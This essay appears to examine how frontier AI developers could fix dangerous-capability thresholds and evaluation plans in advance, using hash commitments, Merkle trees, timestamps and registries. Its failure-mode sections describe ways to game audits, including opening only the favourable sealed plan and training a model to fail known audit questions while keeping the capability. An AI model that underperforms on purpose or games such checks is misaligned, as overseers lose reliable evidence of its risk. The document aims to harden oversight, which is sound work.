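The number of conditions a model must meet matters as much as the conditions themselves. Suppose there are five conditions and a borderline model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. It would reach the higher level 97% of the time if it had to meet at least one, 50% of the time if it had to meet at least three, and only 3% of the time if it had to meet all five. A developer that fixes the five numerical thresholds but decides later how to combine them therefore keeps most of its freedom to choose the result.

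STREAM grades the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could meet both requirements with an absurdly high threshold if it stated the threshold clearly. This would still be an improvement, because outsiders could criticise the threshold before the model was released.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave concrete conditions that would have changed their conclusions. OpenAI had indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not directly explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower risk level. All three reports came out before the standard, so they show what developers did before it existed, not how they responded to it. They were also among the most detailed reports of the time, which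 suggests that others were no better.

The same comparison recommends that developers publish an indicative list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. This is a modest request, since developers could still weigh all the evidence and depart from the list, but they would have to explain why they did.

### Thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three developers' thresholds for automated AI research are the easiest to compare because all three have included a number at some point. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from Stelling and colleagues' review, and either company may have changed its policy since. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026.

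| Developer | Number | Main judgement left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI progress doubles in speed, or models can replace all its researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five | Whether automation plausibly caused much of the doubling |
| OpenAI | A generation's worth of improvement takes one-fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months | What counts as equivalent progress |
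| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None; version 2.0 gave doubling as an example | What counts as "substantially accelerating" |

Google DeepMind moved most clearly from numerical thresholds to judgement. Version 2.0 of its framework described a model that substantially accelerated AI progress compared with 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also merged two hacking thresholds that had quantitative benchmarks into one broader definition. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can loosen its public wording without loosening its internal practice, but outsiders can check only the wording.

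Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked levels of capability to required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The policy as it stood in 2025 allowed deployment if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place.

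Version 3.0 replaced this structure on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. When a model crosses a threshold, the policy now calls for a "strong argument" that the risk remains low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

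The new policy also requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic aims to have outsiders review them. Their reviews could reveal weak reasoning that a fixed score would miss. But an outsider can no longer compare a score in a system card with a published rule and work out what Anthropic should do next.

Judgement had become important before the rewrite. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its existing threshold for automated AI research, but said ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on sabotage risk instead of relying on those assessments alone.

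In April, Anthropic clarified that its new research threshold meant doubling the speed of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Readers had noticed that the February wording could mean either. Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year that brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The policy defines the capability clearly but does not specify which measurement would show that a model had reached it.

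Other developers' policies include numbers even less often. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve companies and scored eight of them at 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds. No company scored above 10% for measurable misuse safeguard targets, such as a maximum attack success rate. Without such a target, the developer can define the action that follows even a complete capability threshold however it likes.

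### Does fixing a plan in advance help?

Psychology provides some evidence. In a large replication project that Vaccaro cites, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications found one, and their effects were about half as large as the originals. Many psychologists responded by preregistering their studies. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies do, as we would expect if preregistration reduced selective analysis and reporting.

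However, researchers chose whether to preregister. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or may have studied more doubtful hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference preregistration caused. A plan also has to be specific enough to rule out convenient alternatives, and someone has to compare the plan with the published result and act on any difference. The regulator of American clinical trials seldom acted when results were late.

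A closer example is Anthropic's disclosure in October 2024 that it had departed from its own policy in several ways during the policy's first year. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others, without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer described in the policy.

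Anthropic considered the risk from all of these departures minimal and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. Readers could recognise the missed deadline and the replaced tasks as departures only because the policy had been specific. But Anthropic also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Because specific commitments make lapses visible, a developer that lapses has a reason to be less specific next time. Testers would strengthen that reason if they treated every small departure as misconduct.

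### Changing a threshold openly

A threshold that never changed would soon be useless, because tests become saturated and a score that was alarming one year may be routine for harmless models the next. Threat models also improve. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 to match the threat more closely. A developer that finds a flaw in its test also shouldn't have to keep using it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a developer may change a registered interpretation, as long as it acknowledges the change.

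The developer should record each change in a dated log, with the old and new wording, the reason, and whether anyone involved had already seen results for the model in question. Anthropic's public log comes close. It lists the policy's versions with their dates, links to marked-up copies for half of them, and often gives reasons. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's policies and found weaker wording without a clear explanation. They say this ambiguity matters most when a change is made close to an important release.

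For the first model affected, the developer should also report the result under both the old and new rules. Suppose the biology test has a threshold of 50% in March, based on the experts' average score. In June the developer retests the experts with better incentives, finds that they average 58%, and raises the threshold to match. Its next model scores 54%, with an interval from 51% to 57%. The developer would then report that the model reached the March threshold but not the June one. Readers who find the new expert study convincing can accept the June result, and those who suspect the developer raised the threshold to avoid delay can see how the change affected the result.

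Reporting results from both the old and new versions of a test takes little work if only the scoring or the threshold has changed, because the developer can recalculate the old result from its per-item data. If the questions or tools have changed, the developer has to run the old test again. Anthropic believed its replacement autonomy tasks were a stronger test than the original ones, and readers could have checked this if it had reported results on both sets for the same model.

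There should also be a rule for when a changed threshold takes effect. A stricter threshold can apply immediately, since it doesn't help the developer avoid safeguards. A looser threshold should normally wait for the next model if the developer has already seen the current model's scores. An exception may be reasonable when the old test is plainly broken, for example because its answer key is wrong, but an outside reviewer should confirm the fault.

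A developer may worry that a public threshold would reveal sensitive details of a biology test or give staff a target to train towards. It can instead deposit the plan with a government institute, or keep the plan secret until testing is over and then prove that the plan hasn't changed.

Outsiders can also test the change log for bias. If honest revisions were equally likely to loosen or tighten a threshold, six in a row would all loosen it 1.6% of the time, which is below the 2.5% false-alarm rate. But a developer that began with deliberately cautious thresholds would have good reason to loosen them as it learned more. The tester should therefore read the stated reasons before treating such a run as evidence of bias, and check how many of the changes altered the outcome for a model about to be released.

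## Checking a hash commitment to an evaluation plan

Before testing begins, a developer can publish a hash commitment, a short code computed from its evaluation plan. The developer can then keep the plan secret during testing and still prove afterwards that it hasn't changed.

The code comes from an irreversible hash function, the kind Hashmarks uses to conceal the answers to sensitive tests. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always produces the same code, and any change to the file changes the code.

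*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties a commitment needs. It must be binding, so the developer can't open the same commitment to reveal two different plans. It must also be hiding, so outsiders can't learn anything about the plan from the published code.

SHA-256 is binding in practice because there are so many possible codes. A developer would have to try about 2¹²⁸ files to find two plans with the same code, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion files per second. Hiding the plan also requires a random secret.

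### From sealed plan to opened plan

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. The developer writes the plan in one plain-text file, including the test version, checkpoint, settings, scoring rule, threshold and resulting action.
2. It has a computer generate a secret of 64 random characters and adds this as the last line.
3. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the file and publishes it, labelled with the model and test, on a site where someone else records the time.
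4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the file, including the secret.
6. Anyone who wants to check recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one.

Checking the hash takes one command on an ordinary computer. A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because saving the file in another program can change invisible characters such as line endings. The developer should therefore keep an untouched copy. If the hashes match, the checker still has to compare the plan with the system card, item by item. For example, the plan might specify 400 questions while the system card describes 380.

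### Why the plan needs a random secret

Suppose the plan is one line, "The model reaches the threshold if it scores at least N%", where N is a whole number from 0 to 100. An outsider who guesses the wording can hash all 101 versions in a fraction of a second and see which one matches the commitment. A longer plan is no safer if the outsider knows everything except N, for instance because the developer reused its last plan and changed only the threshold.

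With the secret added, the outsider would have to guess both the threshold and the secret, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets for each of the 101 thresholds. Hashmarks can't use a hidden secret because testers have to compute the hashes themselves.

The secret needs a fixed length or its own line. Otherwise a developer could move characters between the plan and the secret without changing the hash. For example, a plan ending in "at least 5" with a secret beginning "0f3a" produces the same joined text as a plan ending in "at least 50" with a secret beginning "f3a". The developer could then choose between the two thresholds after the test.

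### Revealing some items with a Merkle tree

A developer that hashes a whole set of test questions as one file has to reveal all of them or none. A Merkle tree lets it commit to the whole set and then reveal questions individually. With four questions, the developer hashes each one together with its own secret to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes these in pairs, hashes the two results together, and publishes the final hash, known as the root:

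root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that question 3 was in the set, the developer reveals the question, its secret, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). A checker computes h₃ from the question and secret, hashes it with h₄, hashes H(h₁, h₂) with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The other three questions stay hidden. A proof needs only 9 extra hashes for a set of 400 questions and 12 for a file of 4,000 attempts.

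Each item needs its own secret because many items are easy to guess. A row containing only a known item code and a score of 0 or 1 has two possible versions, so an outsider could find the score by hashing both. The plan should also state the number of items, because a Merkle proof shows that a question belonged to the set but not how many other questions the developer included.

Someone other than the developer should choose which items to reveal, as with samples of transcripts. Suppose a developer has changed the scores of 6 out of 400 attempts, and reviewers can compare 50 scores with the matching transcripts. A random sample of 50 would include at least one altered score 55% of the time, but a developer choosing the sample would leave out all six.

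*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes drawing the sample with random numbers that a public source releases on a schedule. If the developer signs its commitment during one round, the number released two rounds later determines the sample. Servers refuse to register the commitment if that number is due within a second, so the developer can't know in advance which items it will have to reveal.

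The developer could still register again and hope for a better sample. In the example, five registrations would give it a 95% chance of getting at least one sample with no altered scores. Reviewers therefore need a record of every commitment, including those the developer abandoned.

### Proving that the plan came first

A hash can show that a plan hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash, but not when that was. Several research papers from 2026 use hashed plans, and they differ considerably in how strong their evidence for the date is.

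Some papers rely on the history of the researchers' own code repository. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) lists eleven hashed plans and acknowledges that the hashes don't date them. According to the repository, the first plan preceded its data by 77 minutes. But the date of a change normally comes from the clock on the author's computer, which the author can set to any time. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) is a set of studies on the prompts and software around language models. It also records the hash and time of a frozen plan in a repository update, which by itself has the same weakness.

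When a test is very short, it is even harder to prove that its thresholds were set before the result was known. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026), one calculation took only a few seconds, and its thresholds and result were added to the repository in the same update. The paper acknowledges that it can't prove its claim that the thresholds came first.

An outside registry provides better evidence. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) registered its plan in two parts with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry that dated each part before the corresponding round of testing began. The plan listed hashes of the settings files, and the software would not run if the frozen code had changed. The registrations stayed private until the paper appeared, so a developer could use a similar arrangement for a sensitive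 plan.

Detailed run logs can also connect the results to the plan. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had each log record the exact version of the repository that ran and whether it contained unsaved changes. One run started 18 seconds after he saved its rules, and to fake that order he would have had to invent hours of model output. One smaller run contained unsaved changes, which he disclosed. He plans to add a registry and cryptographic timestamps for his next series.

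Even an independent timestamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain time, not that the tests came later. *Fresh-Challenge VDF Attestations for Model-Relative Response Latency* (2026) explains more generally that a timestamp on a finished computation dates its publication, and the computation could have taken place much earlier. The remedy is to make the computation depend on a value that nobody could have predicted.

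For a dangerous capability evaluation, the developer could register its plan, wait for the next public random number, and use that number to set the order of the questions. Genuine logs with the questions in that order would have to come from runs made after registration. This would not stop the developer from running the same questions privately beforehand and writing a plan to suit the results.

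Withholding the questions until the developer has registered its plan would prevent this. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of AI models and financial markets, used a software lock on the price data for its final test. The lock checked a hash of the plan, settings and analysis code, and the software logged every read of the data. The researchers ran the lock themselves, so a government institute could provide a more convincing check by withholding new biology questions until it had received the developer's hash.

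### How a sealed plan can mislead

| Failure | What outsiders would see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several sealed plans, only the favourable one opened | Unopened hashes, if they know where to look | A numbered public log with one commitment per model and test |
| Plan written after pilot runs | Often nothing; sometimes logs older than the timestamp | A required list of pilot runs; new questions released after registration |
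| Vague plan | A matching hash, but wording that fits several outcomes | A custodian who checks the plan for gaps before registration |
| Plan never opened | No plan by the promised date | A compulsory opening date and a custodian with a copy |
| Different checkpoint tested | Names or weight hashes that differ between the plan, the logs and the release | A commitment to the model's weights before testing |

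The easiest way to cheat is to seal several plans and open only the one that suits the result. Suppose a developer seals five plans for one biology test, with thresholds of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The model scores 52%, so the developer opens the 55% plan and reports that the model is below the threshold. The plan matches its hash, and the timestamp is genuine. If the developer posted the other four hashes elsewhere without labels, outsiders would not know that they were plans for the same test.

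A numbered public log solves this if readers accept only the plans in it. Each entry should name the model and test, and each combination should have one active plan. If the developer finds a flaw, it can register a replacement under the next number, and both plans should become public on the same day.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, follows a similar rule for corrections. He corrects a locked plan only by creating a new version with its own hash, and he must mention the change when reporting any results under that version.

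Pilot runs are harder to police because a developer may have good reasons for them, such as checking that its software works. The plan should list them so that readers can judge how much earlier results influenced the final threshold. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) takes this approach by disclosing what contact the researchers had with the data before they fixed their plan.

*How a Prediction Dies* (2026) acknowledges that its criterion was locked 3.4 days before the final judgement, but after some of the data had come in. It doesn't claim strict preregistration, but argues that settling the criterion through open challenges is a legitimate alternative. This may be reasonable for a research project, but a developer that adjusts its threshold while results arrive has an obvious opportunity to favour itself.

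Xu and Chen registered their fourth study with OSF but didn't commit one set of hashes before the first replication run, so they labelled all the study's results descriptive instead of treating them as confirmation of their hypotheses. A developer that missed a similar step could still publish its score, but shouldn't use it as the main evidence that a model is safe.

Hashing makes a vague plan harder to catch, because outsiders can't read it until the tests are over. A custodian, such as a government institute, a registry or an auditor, could check the plan earlier. It would keep a copy of the plan and its secret, send back incomplete plans, and publish the plan on the agreed date if the developer didn't. The custodian could leak the plan, so the developer has to trust its security. The public needs to trust the custodian less, because a substituted plan wouldn't match the published hash.

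### Counting every audit that starts

The number of sealed plans also affects the statistics, because each extra test is another chance to get a favourable result by luck. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit AI agents that do research, the Discovery Certification Protocol, which takes this into account. Suppose an agent reports a good result after dozens of experiments. Under the protocol, fresh agents get the same starting information, but not the first agent's history or any new measurements. If one of them reaches roughly the same score, the audit rejects the claim that the result depended on the experiments.

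The auditor registers the rules before the original run. Every audit that starts uses part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if nobody finishes the audit. A researcher therefore can't run five audits, report the one that passed, and calculate its error rate as if it were the only one.

The same accounting would work for a dangerous capability evaluation. Suppose a regulator accepts a 2.5% chance of clearing a model that succeeds on 10% of hacking tasks. With one test, the model has to fail all 36 of 36 tasks to be cleared. If the developer wants the option to start five tests and rely on any pass, the error rate for each test has to drop to 0.5%, and the model has to fail all 51 of 51 tasks.

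Ning and colleagues ran audits on two real datasets. In each audit, all 96 fresh agents failed to match the original result, so the chance that another such agent would succeed is at most 4.7%, with 99% confidence. When the timeout rule changed in one audit, they reported the decision under both the old and new rules, and the final verdict was the same. In the other audit, a protected measurement had been altered, so they marked the affected check as incomplete.

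These results are not independent certification, because Ning and colleagues collected and checked the records themselves. They say a formal certificate would require an outside authority to hold the sealed test and record each audit before it begins. Without that authority, a dishonest developer could leave a failed audit out of the log so that it wouldn't count against the developer's budget.

### The nearest examples from AI developers

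A brief search of research papers and of web pages about Anthropic and OpenAI found no frontier developer that had published a hash of its plan before a dangerous capability evaluation. The search did not cover news reports, or other developers in any depth, so it could easily have missed a case.

Anthropic has used hashes to commit to findings. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Describing them would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes of documents about some of the flaws. It promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

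Revealing the document behind a hash would prove that Anthropic already had it in April. It wouldn't show how many attempts the model had needed, or whether Anthropic had chosen its measure of success beforehand. The deadline for revealing the document is also hard for outsiders to enforce, because it runs from the date of Anthropic's private report. A fixed date published beside each hash would be easier to check.

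A mathematics challenge from early 2026 shows why both sides of a test may need to commit. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Encryption has a practical advantage over hashing, because anyone with the key can recover the answers. A developer that hashes its plan and deletes the only copy can never prove what it committed to, because the plan cannot be recovered from the hash.

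OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that for some problems OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgement, and that staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. A sealed plan could have set in advance the number of attempts, the help staff could give and how an answer would be chosen. On a dangerous capability evaluation, a developer could use the same choices to lower its score.

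Reporting templates have begun to address such commitments. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers whether a report mentions any verifiable cryptographic commitment. It also covers whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, which a hash of the final plan would not reveal.

### Proving which model produced the results

Even if an opened plan matches its hash, it may describe a bad test, and the developer may have ignored the plan or invented the outputs. *snaproot* (2026), a system that records file hashes on a blockchain, has the same limitation. If someone fakes a file before registering it, every later check will confirm that the fake hasn't changed.

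A commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can make it harder for a developer to test one checkpoint and release another. For models that anyone can download, Vaccaro recommends including a hash of the exact checkpoint in the plan, so that outsiders can check it against their own copy. For a private model, only someone with access to the weights can make that comparison. If the developer writes its plan before training has finished, it needs to add a second commitment to the final weights before the first test.

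A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, would let outsiders check more without seeing the weights. A developer who had published a commitment to a model's weights could use one to prove that the model achieved a certain score on a set of questions. Further proofs could show that the answers customers later received came from the same weights.

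Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes of this kind and found six at least partly vulnerable to cheating by the provider. The proof applies only to the questions in the audit, and the provider often knows them before it finalises the model. It can then design its training data so that the model behaves well on those questions and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, a model could pass an audit requiring 99% accuracy yet score only about 30% on fresh examples of the same kind.

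On a dangerous capability evaluation, a dishonest developer would want the reverse, a model that fails the known questions but can still answer others. The experiments covered accuracy, fairness and privacy, so they don't show how easy it would be to make such a model. But a valid proof of a low score would not rule one out.

Their remedy is test data that is independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the developer would commit to its weights before seeing the questions, and the auditor would use new questions each time. The auditor could also publish a hash of the questions beforehand, to prove it hadn't chosen them after learning about the model's weaknesses.

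Secure hardware could provide evidence about how the developer ran the test. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can report which program it ran. It could hash the weights and software during an evaluation and confirm that the same ones were in use after release. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) estimated that this was one to four years away. It was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or the method would need new ones.

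*Beyond Training* (2026) looked at three vendors of commercial testing services, including Amazon and Google, and found that none cryptographically signed its evaluation results. A signature would make later changes to a result detectable, but it could not show that the developer had given the model the right tools or enough attempts.
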